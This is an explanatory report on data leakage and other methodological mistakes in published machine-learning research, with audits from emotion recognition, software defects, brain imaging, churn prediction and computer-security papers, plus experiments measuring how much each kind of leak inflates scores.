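This probably happens because a segment most resembles other segments from the same minute, which all carry the same label, so the classifier only has to recognise the minute. When Khan and colleagues kept all segments of a recording on the same side of the train-test split, accuracy on DEAP stayed around 52% however short the segments were, so this simple method had detected almost nothing about emotion. Tuning on the test data had a smaller effect, but it still raised accuracy on the watermelon data from 50.5% to 77.6%.

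Readers of these papers would also have had trouble noticing that a score was unremarkable. Khan and colleagues found 21 comparable papers with a table of earlier results, and only four of those tables included a result better than the paper's own. Thirteen of the 21 left out at least three earlier models that had scored higher. If leakage has pushed published scores above 90%, a team that splits its data properly and reports 60% will look as if it has failed.

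### Defect prediction: a random sample

Destefanis and colleagues audited 101 randomly selected papers on software defects, so their audit comes closest to giving a rate for a whole field. However, their total of 427 issues is not comparable with the 648 papers on the list, because only one of the nine issues they checked for is leakage.

| Issue | Papers (of 101) |
|---|---|
| No link to the code | 82 |
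| Misleading measures of performance | 68 |
| No sign of how much the results vary | 59 |
| Article behind a paywall | 50 |
| No way to compare the result with guessing | 43 |
| Too little detail to reproduce the study | 42 |
| No link to the data | 34 |
| No test on unseen data, or unclear | 31 |
| Many statistical tests without correction | 18 |

Of the 31 papers in the second-to-last row, 24 did not test their models on unseen data and seven were unclear about it. That gives a rate of 24% to 31% for the field, with a margin of error of about nine points. The rate covers only the crudest type of leakage, because Destefanis and colleagues checked whether a paper tested on unseen data but not whether it did so properly. A study that shuffled old and new versions of a program together would still pass their check.

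Some of the other issues can mislead a reader as badly as leakage does. For example, 38 papers reported accuracy, which is as uninformative here as it was for the loans because bugs are rare in most of these datasets. A paywall doesn't make an analysis wrong, but it counted as an issue, which is one reason only one paper had none. Destefanis and colleagues accept that not all the issues are fatal.

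They sampled about 20 papers from each year to look for a trend and found no improvement between 2019 and 2023. Papers with fewer issues were hardly more likely to be cited. Two papers contained phrases such as "novel insects" where the authors must have meant "new bugs", which is usually a sign that somebody has run a text through translation software to evade plagiarism checks. Both had passed peer review, and other researchers had cited them. Destefanis and colleagues asked the authors, editors and publishers to retract them, without success.

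### Scores that the experiment could not have produced

Sometimes you can spot an error from the reported numbers alone. Suppose the loan group from the first section reports a recall of 80.5%. That is impossible because its test set contains 100 defaults, so recall must be a whole-number percentage.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents a program that applies this reasoning to several scores at once. The user enters the number of positive and negative cases in the test set, and the program searches for any combination of right and wrong answers that would give all the reported scores after rounding. If there is none, either the scores are wrong or the test was not the one described. The program doesn't rely on probability, so it raises no false alarms as long as the user has understood the test correctly.

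The method comes from an earlier study, *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), which covers 100 papers on tracing the blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Most researchers in this field use the same 20 test images. The retina fills a disc in the middle of each picture, and the pixels outside it, about 30% of the total, are obviously not vessels. Some researchers measure accuracy on the disc alone and others on the whole picture, and they seldom say which. A segmentation method that is right on 95% of the pixels in the disc and all of those outside scores 95% on the disc alone and 96.5% on the whole picture.

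About 30% of the scores in the 100 papers fitted neither approach. The others fitted only one, and most of the papers ranked methods by comparing scores of the two kinds. The 30% is a share of scores on one task in medical image processing, but Destefanis and colleagues cite it as the share of papers in the whole field that have inconsistencies.

An inconsistent score is a reporting error, not leakage, although the same program can sometimes expose a leak. Researchers who predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the womb often use a dataset of 300 recordings, only 38 of them positive cases. Many balance the two groups by oversampling, which means generating artificial examples of the rarer one. If they do this before splitting the data, near-copies of training recordings end up in the test set. Vandewiele and colleagues, whose review is the preterm-birth entry on the list, rebuilt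 the methods of 11 papers with nearly perfect scores and found that this was the most likely cause in all 11.

Fazekas and Kovács checked one of those papers using only its published scores. It reported 94.47% accuracy and 91.39% recall under five-fold cross-validation. There are 918 ways to distribute the 38 positive and 262 negative recordings over the five folds, and none could have produced those scores. The scores are possible with 244 positive recordings, the number after oversampling. Fazekas and Kovács's program can't detect a leak that leaves the size of the test set unchanged, so it would have missed the imputation errors in the civil-war papers.

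They also tried it on seven of the ten most-cited papers on classifying skin lesions. Two passed, and three had a few mismatches that could be typing errors. In the sixth, all 20 sets of scores were impossible for the test set described. The seventh weighted its scores in an unusual way that made sensitivity (another name for recall) identical to accuracy.

### The REFORMS checklist

Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets deal only with leakage, but they later followed them with a checklist for a whole project. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version, which has 32 items in eight sections: study goals, reproducibility, data quality, data preparation, modelling, leakage, measures of performance and their uncertainty, and the limits of the findings.

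To write the checklist, the 19 researchers began with three existing ones, one from a machine-learning conference and two from medicine, and revised the items until they agreed. They dropped items that would apply to only a few kinds of study. Authors can fill in the checklist while they work, a reviewer who has doubts about a paper can ask for it, and a journal can require it. Kapoor and colleagues expect it to be less useful where a prediction is easy to verify directly, for example by testing a proposed drug in a laboratory.

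The first item in the *REFORMS* checklist calls for researchers to state the population their claim is about. According to the appendix to *REFORMS*, only nine of 32 quantitative papers in one volume of a leading sociology journal gave enough information for a reader to identify the population with confidence. Without that information, nobody can judge whether the test set is a fair sample. In the leakage section, researchers have to justify that their study is free of the main types of leakage, according to Princeton University's *REFORMS* website. The performance section calls for estimates of uncertainty, which would probably have been large for a civil-war model tested on 11 onsets.

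Kapoor and colleagues argue that checklists have worked elsewhere, citing studies in which they improved reporting, but better reporting is not the same as fewer errors. In an example from their appendix, reviewers of education research could detect missing data in 16% of studies published in 1999 and 42% of those from 2003. The share rose because an American Psychological Association task force had recommended fuller reporting in between. The earlier studies had missing data too, but readers couldn't see it. If REFORMS improves reporting in the same way, the next audit may well find more mistakes than the last.

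Other examples in the appendix are less encouraging. TRIPOD, one of the two medical checklists behind REFORMS, was published in 2015. Of 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning to predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes, only 44 reported how they handled missing data. In 1,792 biomedical papers, researchers promised to share their data on request, but for 93% of the papers they did not.

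The emotion-recognition audit is the strongest argument for a checklist. Khan and colleagues found errors in 88 papers by reading them, so peer reviewers with a list of the right questions could have found many of the same errors.

Nobody appears to have tested whether researchers who fill in REFORMS make fewer mistakes. Its developers' announcement, AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, calls a checklist "far from enough" to fix the field's problems. Testing its effect is hard partly because few researchers use reporting standards at all. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a newer checklist for studies that use language models to summarise medical texts, drew on a review of 216 such studies. The review rated 192 of them as having a high risk of bias, and 211 did not refer to any reporting standard. The five that did are too few to show whether doing so helped.

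## How much each kind of leakage raises a score

A count of papers with leakage doesn't separate harmless leaks from those that invalidate a result. To tell them apart, researchers can run an analysis twice, once correctly and once with a single leak added on purpose, and compare the scores.

Simon Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* compares correct and leaky versions of the same analysis on 2,047 public datasets. Each dataset is a table with a yes-or-no outcome, and a typical one has about 1,900 rows and 18 features. Both versions use the same rows and the same five-fold cross-validation, so the leak is the only difference between them. Ankit Sharma's *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* covers only eight datasets, two of them artificial. It tests five leaks on each dataset, with three types of model and five random splits, for 600 paired comparisons.

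| Leak | Average change in AUC, Roth | Average change in AUC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features before splitting | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians before splitting | not tested | −0.001 |
| Selecting features before splitting | +0.001 to +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Target encoding before splitting | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Copies of test rows in the training data | +0.001 to +0.073 | +0.015 |
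| Keeping the best of ten configurations on the test data | +0.040 | not tested |
| Keeping the best of ten random seeds on the test data | +0.045 | not tested |
| Stopping training when the test score peaks | +0.008 | not tested |
| Shuffling data that have a time order | +0.023 | not tested |

These effects are not additive. When Roth put four leaks in one analysis, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 92% of datasets.

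Scaling makes features comparable, usually by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Textbooks tell students to calculate both from the training data alone. Roth agrees, but ignoring the advice had no measurable effect. No preparation step of this kind raised AUC by more than 0.005, and three in sequence lowered it by 0.007. Including the test rows hardly changes the average income of 1,900 borrowers, and that average contains no information about which of them defaulted.

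Leaky imputation inflated scores much less in Sharma's experiment than in the civil-war papers. Sharma deleted only 20% of the values, at random, and replaced them with the median of their column, which doesn't depend on the outcome. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in nearly a whole test set with a program that used the outcome. How much harm a step does depends mainly on whether it gives the model information about the test labels.

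Both studies cover only yes-or-no predictions from tables, with no images, text or neural networks, and most of the datasets are clean academic ones. The effects also vary widely around the averages. In Sharma's experiment, target encoding added 0.098 to the AUC on a dataset about extramarital affairs, but almost nothing on a wine dataset where the correct score was already 0.997. Roth also has an interest in the subject, as the developer of a software package meant to make leaky analyses impossible to write. The experiments used other software, and Roth says the ranking came from the measurements, but has not yet released the raw results.

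### Choosing on the test data

Suppose ten models are each right on 80% of cases in the long run, and a team scores them all on the same 400 test cases. The standard error of each score, roughly how far luck typically moves it from 80%, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the centre, so the best model will score about 83% on the test but will still be right on only 80% of new cases.

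This bonus is smaller when the scores' errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.75, the bonus halves to 1.5 points. More test data also shrinks it. With 4,000 independent cases per score instead of 400, the standard error is 0.6 points and the bonus is about 1 point.

Roth measured the effect of choosing a model configuration on the test data, using real datasets and 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees. The leaky version kept whichever of ten configurations scored best on the test data, and the correct version used one picked at random. The leaky version's AUC was 0.040 higher on average, and higher in 92% of datasets. With five configurations to choose from, the gain was 0.022.

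Some of this gain is real. Random forests outperform single decision trees on many datasets, so a team that chose its model without leakage would also do better than a random pick. Roth estimates that luck explains about 90% of the gain on datasets of around 2,000 rows, but only 8% on those with 100,000, where the gain is still 0.035.

The estimate depends on a separate experiment with random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Roth assumes that versions of a model trained from different seeds are equally good, so any gain from keeping the best one is luck. Keeping the best of ten added 0.045. In another experiment in the same paper, however, random forests gained only 0.016 from ten seeds and 0.026 from a hundred, and logistic regression gained nothing because it produces the same model from any seed. The paper uses both 0.045 and 0.016 as the effect of ten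 seeds without explaining the difference. If 0.016 is right, luck accounts for less than half of the 0.040.

Roth also reports that the gain from choosing a seed falls from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, and concludes that larger datasets are safe from this effect. But a gain from luck should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, which would give about 0.037 at 5,000. The two figures come from different groups of datasets, which may explain much of the drop. The experiments therefore show that choosing on test data inflates scores on datasets of ordinary size, but they don't establish by how much.

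Researchers can also make choices without noticing, such as which performance measure to use. Roth compared logistic regression and random forests on 100 datasets, using six common measures, including AUC, accuracy and recall. On 31 of the datasets, the better model depended on the measure.

The usual confidence intervals are too narrow, so they understate how much a score could vary by chance. A researcher typically takes the five scores from five-fold cross-validation, divides their standard deviation by √5, and reports the average plus or minus about twice the result. This treats the five scores as independent, although any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data.

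To test these intervals, Roth held back half of each dataset, calculated a 95% interval from the other half, and checked whether it contained the model's AUC on the held-back rows. It did only 55% of the time, and the figure was about the same for small and large datasets. Leaving out the division by √5 raised it to 87%. Part of the shortfall comes from the check itself, because the AUC on the held-back rows is also an estimate. If it is as uncertain as the cross-validation score, even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time, which is still far above 55%.

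### Labels that get into the features

Most models need numbers, so researchers convert categories such as postcodes. Target encoding replaces each category with its average outcome, so a postcode where 12% of loans defaulted becomes 0.12. If the loan group calculates these averages before splitting the data, each test loan's outcome helps determine one of its own features.

The leak is worst when categories are rare, because each loan then makes up a larger share of its category's average. Suppose 10% of loans default, regardless of postcode. If every postcode has two loans, a test loan that defaulted gets a value of 0.5 or 1, and one that was repaid gets 0 or 0.5. This feature alone would have an AUC of 0.955, even though it has no real predictive value. With 50 loans per postcode, the AUC would be about 0.63, because one default moves the average by only 0.02, which is small compared with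 the chance differences between postcodes.

Sharma found the same pattern after adding a column of random categories to each dataset and training a logistic regression. The leak added 0.059 to the AUC with about two cases per category, 0.029 with five, 0.012 with ten and 0.006 with fifty. These gains are smaller than in the loan example partly because the models also had useful features, which left less room for improvement.

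Selecting features before the split also uses the test labels, and it raises the score most when there are many features. In Roth's experiments it added 0.001 on datasets with more rows than features, but 0.018 on those with more than one feature for every ten rows. Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of random numbers to each dataset, which explains why its average increase of 0.019 is close to Roth's higher figure.

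Brain imaging is an extreme case, with tens of thousands of features and often only a few hundred people. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted young people's age, reasoning test scores and attention problems from connectomes. Each connectome records how closely activity in each pair of 268 brain regions rises and falls together, which gives nearly 36,000 features, and the models kept the best 5%. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values in a dataset of 424 to 605 participants, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

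| Prediction | Correct analysis | Features selected before splitting | 20% of participants duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Leakage raised scores most where the true signal was weakest. Correctly analysed, the scans did not predict attention problems at all, but with leaky feature selection they appeared to do so moderately well. A 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people seems to have made this mistake. According to Rosenblatt and colleagues, its model had no predictive power once other researchers removed the leak from its feature selection. The journal has retracted the article, which had 254 citations.

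Leaky feature selection also changed which brain connections the model relied on. Across the study's four datasets, its weights correlated with those of a model trained without the leak at between 0.39 and 0.72, so a neuroscientist using the leaky model to learn about the brain could draw the wrong conclusions.

Other leaks had little effect or lowered the score. Correcting all the data at once for differences between scanning sites changed almost nothing, and adjusting for background variables in the same way reduced the correlation by up to 0.09.

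In small samples, the effect of a leak was hard to predict. Rosenblatt and colleagues put members of the same family in both the training and test sets and predicted reasoning scores. The change in correlation ranged from −0.34 to +0.25 with 100 participants, depending on the random draw, and from −0.12 to +0.13 with 400. Taking the median over several random splits narrowed the range. Researchers who split a small sample only once therefore cannot tell whether a leak raised or lowered their score.

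Leakage may explain why some autism studies report much higher scores than others, but the studies also differ in the data they used. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a contest to diagnose autism from brain scans, in which the organisers kept the test data secret. The best entries had an AUC of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 at a hospital site added later. Some published studies report accuracies of 95% to 100%, and the paper attributes the difference to leakage. However, those studies also used questionnaires, and the answers may contain much of the diagnosis because clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour. Recent studies of a more standard kind report AUCs of 0.70 to 0.80, no better than the contest.

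### Copies and near-copies

If a test row is also in the training data, a model can score well on it by remembering the answer. This is easier for a decision tree, which can keep splitting until each training row has its own branch, than for logistic regression, which has one weight per feature and cannot store individual rows. In Roth's experiments, decision trees gained more from duplicates than logistic regression did, by 0.011 when 5% of rows were duplicates and by 0.064 at 30%. In Sharma's, random forests gained 0.026 and logistic regression 0.007. These results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's suspicion that leakage makes complex methods look better than they are.

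Duplicates are common in data collected from the internet, especially in code, which programmers copy freely. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) examined SecretBench, a benchmark of 97,479 examples for programs that search code for passwords and keys left in it by mistake. They compared the 200 characters of code on either side of each example and found that 69% were exact copies of at least one other example, 9% were near-copies, and 22% were unique.

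They then trained four models on part of the benchmark under three conditions. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | All examples | Exact copies removed | Tested only on unique examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
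| LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT with a small added classifier | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GraphCodeBERT, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

When the copies were removed, the random forest's recall fell from 86% to 56%, so it missed almost half of the secrets in the strictest test. It had seemed nearly as good as the LSTM before then. GraphCodeBERT, the most complex model, lost the least when fully retrained, so the pattern in Roth's tables does not hold for every kind of model. Its developers had already trained it on 2.3 million functions from public code, which may have made it rely less on memorisation. Some of the fall in scores may also be because the third test used different examples from the first, and unique examples may be harder.

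Some researchers create near-copies themselves when they oversample a rare outcome before splitting the data. The usual method, SMOTE, takes two similar cases with the rare outcome and places an artificial case at a random point on the line between them. If one of the real cases then goes into the test set and the artificial one into the training set, the model has trained on a near-copy of a test case. Some artificial cases also end up in the test set.

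In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) tested how much applying SMOTE before the train-test split can raise a score when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 cases with five random features and labelled 10% of them positive at random. A model trained and tested correctly had an AUC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. Applying SMOTE before the split raised the AUC to 0.95.

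Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt 11 preterm-birth studies, seven of which had reported AUCs, all between 0.89 and 0.99. Their versions of these seven scored between 0.92 and 0.99 when they oversampled before splitting the data, but all 11 methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62 when they oversampled only the training data. Oversampling only the training data usually raised scores by a few points compared with no oversampling.

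This leak also raises scores more on smaller datasets. Roth's version added 0.247 to the AUC with 50 rows and 0.069 with 2,000. The increase was almost the same whether the extra cases came from SMOTE or were plain copies.

Predicting which customers will leave a company poses the same problem, since most customers stay. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, audited a popular dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, of whom 27% left. Published studies report accuracies of up to 99% on it. Roy trained ten types of model on 15 random splits and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. Applying SMOTE before the split raised the average F1 from 0.58 to 0.84. Class weighting, which makes errors on the rare group count for more instead of adding cases as SMOTE does, gave 0.57 in either order.

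Roy's main figure, a rise of 13.1 points, is an average over SMOTE and class weighting. The rise for SMOTE alone is 26 points, which Roy attributes to artificial cases that resemble test cases. Roy found that 36.6% of the artificial cases in the training data had at least one "parent" in the test set, about the 36% expected by chance when the test set holds 20% of the data.

Near-copies probably explain only part of the gain. Oversampling before the split also raises the share of customers in the test set who leave from 27% to half, and the same model gets a higher F1 when the event is more common. Suppose a model catches 80% of the customers who leave and wrongly flags 27% of those who stay. Its F1 is 0.63 on the original customers and 0.77 on a balanced test set. In Roy's audit, logistic regression, which can hardly memorise training examples, rose from 0.63 to 0.78, so most of its gain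 may have come from the change in the test set.

AUC doesn't depend on how common the event is, so it is a better measure of the near-copies' effect. It rose by an average of 5.4 points across SMOTE and class weighting. If class weighting again added nothing, the rise for SMOTE alone would be about 11 points. Neither effect accounts for the 99% accuracy in the literature, since Roy's leaky models reached only 84%, though Roy did not rerun the study that reported 99%.

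### Splits that ignore time or people

Random cross-validation cannot reveal some leaks because it causes them, for example by mixing earlier and later records.

To measure the effect, Roth trained models on earlier rows, tested them on later ones, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. Only 14 of the non-financial datasets had genuine dates. On these, the random split gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, but it was higher in only eight of the 14. On 92 datasets of exchange rates, where past rates should be of little use in predicting future ones, the difference was −0.006. For credit card fraud, it was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions and 0.013 on all 284,000. With so few datasets and such uneven results, the average is a poor guide to how a random split would change the score on any particular dated dataset.

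Splitting one person's measurements between the training and test data causes a similar problem to splitting one recording, as happened in the emotion-recognition audit. Liu and Szirányi may have had this problem in 2021, when they trained a drone to recognise ten gestures that people might use to call for rescue. They filmed six people, extracted 18 joint positions from each frame, used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and reported 99% accuracy.

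Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, argues that this score does not measure how well the model recognises gestures from people it was not trained on, as a rescue drone would need to. Varga's strongest argument is that if the six people contributed about equally, each accounts for about 17% of the frames, so a 10% test set cannot hold all of even one person's frames. Selecting frames at random would put all six people in both the training and test sets, along with almost identical neighbouring frames from the same videos.

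Varga's other evidence is weaker. The training and test scores rose together and there were almost no errors. Having the same people in both sets would produce this pattern, but so would ten gestures that are easy to tell apart. Varga had no corrected score to report, so nobody knows how far the 99% would hold for a seventh person.

### Tools that look for leakage

In the interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, ten engineers at a car maker said they found leaks mostly through general caution and by noticing odd model performance, not with dedicated tools. That works when a leak produces a score of 99% on a hard task, but an AUC that is 0.02 too high just looks like a good result.

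An alternative is to check the code with a program. Many researchers work in notebooks, documents that mix short blocks of code with their output. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) present a checker that detects common forms of leakage between training and test data without running the notebook. They applied it to more than 100,000 public notebooks and found that leakage was pervasive. Roth's overview of such tools mentions a later checker, by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, that follows training and test data through each step of the code and has a precision of 93%.

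*LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a code editor extension that marks leaks in a notebook and suggests corrections, some written by a language model. Researchers can use it to fix leaks while they are still writing the analysis.

Code checkers can flag harmless leaks, such as scaling before the split, so a notebook with leakage doesn't necessarily have wrong results. They also miss problems that don't show in the code, such as two rows that describe the same patient, a feature that records the outcome under another name, or a downloaded file in which another team had already filled in the missing values. Two of the civil-war papers went wrong by using such a file.

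Language models can check a paper's text in addition to its code. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave the gesture paper to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, with the same instructions and no mention of the earlier critique. All six concluded that the test data were not independent of the training data, and gave the six people in the dataset as the reason. Several also suggested the right remedy, which is to train on five people, test on the sixth, and repeat this for each person. Claude noted that the small gap between training and test scores was not conclusive by itself, which is a more careful reading than Varga's.

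Varga describes the test as blind, but the instructions asked the models to determine whether the procedure was "free from data leakage" and told them to look at the split, the errors and the training curves, which are hints a peer reviewer doesn't get. Varga also tested the models on only one paper, which had a flaw that a careful reader could spot from the number of participants. The test included no sound papers, so it can't show how often the models would report leakage where there is none.

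## Computer security: ten mistakes in thirty papers

Leakage is one of ten mistakes that Arp and colleagues looked for in research on computer security. Researchers there use machine learning mostly to detect malicious apps, network intruders, and programming errors that an attacker could exploit. It is easy to overrate these models because what they are meant to detect is usually rare, and the people behind it keep changing their methods to escape notice.

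Arp and colleagues counted how many of 30 published papers made each of the ten mistakes and asked the papers' authors whether they agreed. They also retested four published systems to see how much such mistakes can change a result.

### Choosing and grading the papers

The 30 papers appeared over about ten years at the four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security). Arp and colleagues skimmed the conferences' papers and picked ones that relied heavily on machine learning and covered a wide range of topics. Six are about malware, four about network intrusion, four about software vulnerabilities, and four about website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses from the pattern of encrypted traffic which site somebody is visiting. The other twelve cover topics such as fake accounts, online scams and bots that cheaters use to play computer games for them.

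Six reviewers, all of whom had published on machine learning and security, graded the papers. Two reviewed each paper, and a third joined for disputes. They refined their definitions along the way and twice regraded the papers they had finished. Before they settled their disputes, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.8 as reliable.

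The reviewers settled doubts in the authors' favour. If one reviewer graded a mistake "present" and the other "partly present", the paper got the milder grade. They graded a mistake "not present" if the authors had corrected it or narrowed their claims to allow for it. The grade "unclear from text" did not count against a paper.

At least two of the 30 papers are by members of Arp and colleagues' own team. One presents DREBIN, an Android malware detector, and the other is a 2019 paper on removing experimental bias from malware research. The reviewers found at least three of the ten mistakes in every paper, including these two.

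### The ten mistakes

Two of the mistakes, sampling bias and label inaccuracy, arise when researchers collect data. Sampling bias is common. Only a few public collections of Android apps exist, for example, so researchers mix apps from different sources or generate artificial data. Security data also go out of date quickly. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the study in Communications of the ACM, attributes this to software updates, which change what normal behaviour looks like, and to attackers, who keep trying to get past the detectors. Label inaccuracy occurs, for example, in malware research that relies on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, whose verdicts sometimes conflict.

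Of the three mistakes that occur while researchers build the model, one is letting it learn a spurious correlation. If most of the attacks in a dataset come from one part of the internet, the model may learn to flag addresses from there instead of the attacks. Another mistake is biased parameter selection, which means tuning on the test data. A team might choose an intrusion detector's alarm threshold by looking at the test traffic, then find that it works much less well on the more varied traffic of a real network.

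The remaining mistake at this stage is data snooping, whose three kinds Arp and colleagues call test, temporal and selective snooping:

- Test snooping is using the test set too early, for example to weight each word in a file by how rare it is across training and test files together.
- Temporal snooping ignores the order of events, so a model can train on new variants of a malicious program and then "detect" the older ones. Arp and colleagues also put old, well-known datasets here, because researchers who use them already know from other papers what works.
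- Selective snooping is cleaning the data with hindsight. Some researchers drop every app that only a few antivirus programs flag, which removes the doubtful cases. Others keep only the apps that their analysis system managed to run.

As in Roth's experiments, some of these probably do far more harm than others, but the reviewers counted them all as snooping.

Three more mistakes concern the evaluation. Researchers may use no baseline or a weak one, for example by comparing their system only with close variants of itself. They may report an unsuitable measure, such as accuracy when the attack is rare. They may also commit the base rate fallacy by ignoring how rare attacks are.

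The last two mistakes concern use in the real world. In a lab-only evaluation, researchers test a system under artificial conditions and do not discuss what that leaves out. Many studies of website fingerprinting, for example, cover a short period and assume that people visit only sites on a fixed list. Researchers use an inappropriate threat model when they ignore attackers who target the machine learning model itself, either by disguising their software or by planting misleading examples in the training data. A detector that relies on only a few features is easier to fool, since the attacker has less to change.

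### How often each mistake occurred

The counts in the table are out of 30 papers and come from the chart in which Arp and colleagues report their grades. The second column includes every paper in which the mistake was at least partly present.

| Mistake | At least partly present | Fully present and not discussed | Discussed by the paper's authors | Unclear from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 27 (90%) | 18 (60%) | 6 | 0 |
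| Label inaccuracy | 12 (40%) | 3 (10%) | 6 | 1 |
| Data snooping | 22 (73%) | 17 (57%) | 0 | 4 |
| Spurious correlations | 7 (23%) | 6 (20%) | 1 | 2 |
| Biased parameter selection | 5 (17%) | 3 (10%) | 0 | 16 |
| Inappropriate baseline | 8 (27%) | 6 (20%) | 0 | 1 |
| Inappropriate measures | 16 (53%) | 10 (33%) | 0 | 0 |
| Base rate fallacy | 12 (40%) | 3 (10%) | 3 | 2 |
| Lab-only evaluation | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) | 3 | 0 |
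| Inappropriate threat model | 20 (67%) | 5 (17%) | 14 | 0 |

The thirty papers contain 148 mistakes, about five each. Their authors discussed 22% of the mistakes, including 14 of the 20 weak threat models but none of the 22 cases of data snooping.

One explanation is that researchers don't notice snooping. Another is that it raises their scores, so nothing prompts them to look for it. They do report problems that lower their scores. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2025) reviews 35 papers in which researchers built security classifiers. In 32 of them, they named at least one data problem that had hurt performance, and in 20 the problem was limited or biased training data.

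The low figure for biased parameter selection is misleading because in 16 papers the reviewers could not tell how the authors had tuned their model. Five of the other 14 (36%) had tuned on the test data.

The 90% figure for sampling bias partly reflects how hard it is to get good security data. Arp and colleagues count sampling bias when the data do not "sufficiently represent" the real problem, and they admit that some bias is inevitable in most cases. Reporting an unsuitable measure is easier to avoid, since the team could have reported a better one.

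Every paper had at least one mistake, which is also unsurprising. If the ten mistakes occurred independently at the rates in the table, only about one paper in 4,000 would avoid them all. The rates for individual mistakes are more informative.

### Why a 99% detector can be wrong half the time

To explain the base rate fallacy, Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If there are 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless events, the detector catches 99 of the attacks and raises 100 false alarms, so about half its alarms are wrong.

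For any detector, the precision is

precision = r / (r + f × h)

where r is the recall, f is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that it flags) and h is the number of harmless events per attack. Here that is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 100), or 50%. With 10,000 harmless events per attack, which is not unusual on a network, the precision of the same detector is 1%. For nine in ten alarms to be right at the original ratio, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.11%.

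As in the loan example, the accuracy (99.0%) and the AUC (about 0.99) hide the problem.

Arp and colleagues separate two mistakes. Researchers who report only accuracy have chosen an unsuitable measure. Those who report the 1% false-alarm rate but treat it as negligible have committed the base rate fallacy, because they misinterpret correct numbers. Reporting precision helps only if the test set has a realistic mix of attacks and harmless events. For example, if the test set had one attack for every ten harmless events, the detector's precision would be 91%.

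### Android malware: telling the stores apart

The first of the four retested systems was DREBIN, an Android malware detector. Developers of such detectors often take their data from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but among those that at least ten antivirus programs flag, about 70% come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores this will end up with harmless apps mostly from one store and malicious apps mostly from others, and a model can then score well by telling the stores apart.

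Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. On each dataset they trained a linear support vector machine, a simple model that gives every feature one weight, first with the features of DREBIN and then with those of OPSEQS, another published detector.

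| | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

When all the apps came from one store, DREBIN missed 154 per 1,000 malicious apps instead of 36. Accuracy hardly changed because most of the apps were harmless. The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most strongly towards "harmless", which is evidence that the model had partly learned to recognise the store.

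Malware on Google Play might also be harder to detect because it has already passed Google's own checks, but that is unlikely to be the main reason. When Arp and colleagues took both harmless and malicious apps from a single Chinese store, DREBIN did slightly worse than on Google Play alone, so Chinese malware isn't easier to detect when the harmless apps come from the same place.

Even the lower scores are probably too high. As Arp and colleagues point out, the experiment ignored the dates of the apps. In addition, one app in eleven was malicious, a much larger share than a phone user would encounter. DREBIN's 93.0% precision on the Google Play data implies that it flagged about 0.64% of the harmless apps. If there were one malicious app per 100 harmless ones, its precision would be 57%.

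### Vulnerable code: a simple model does better

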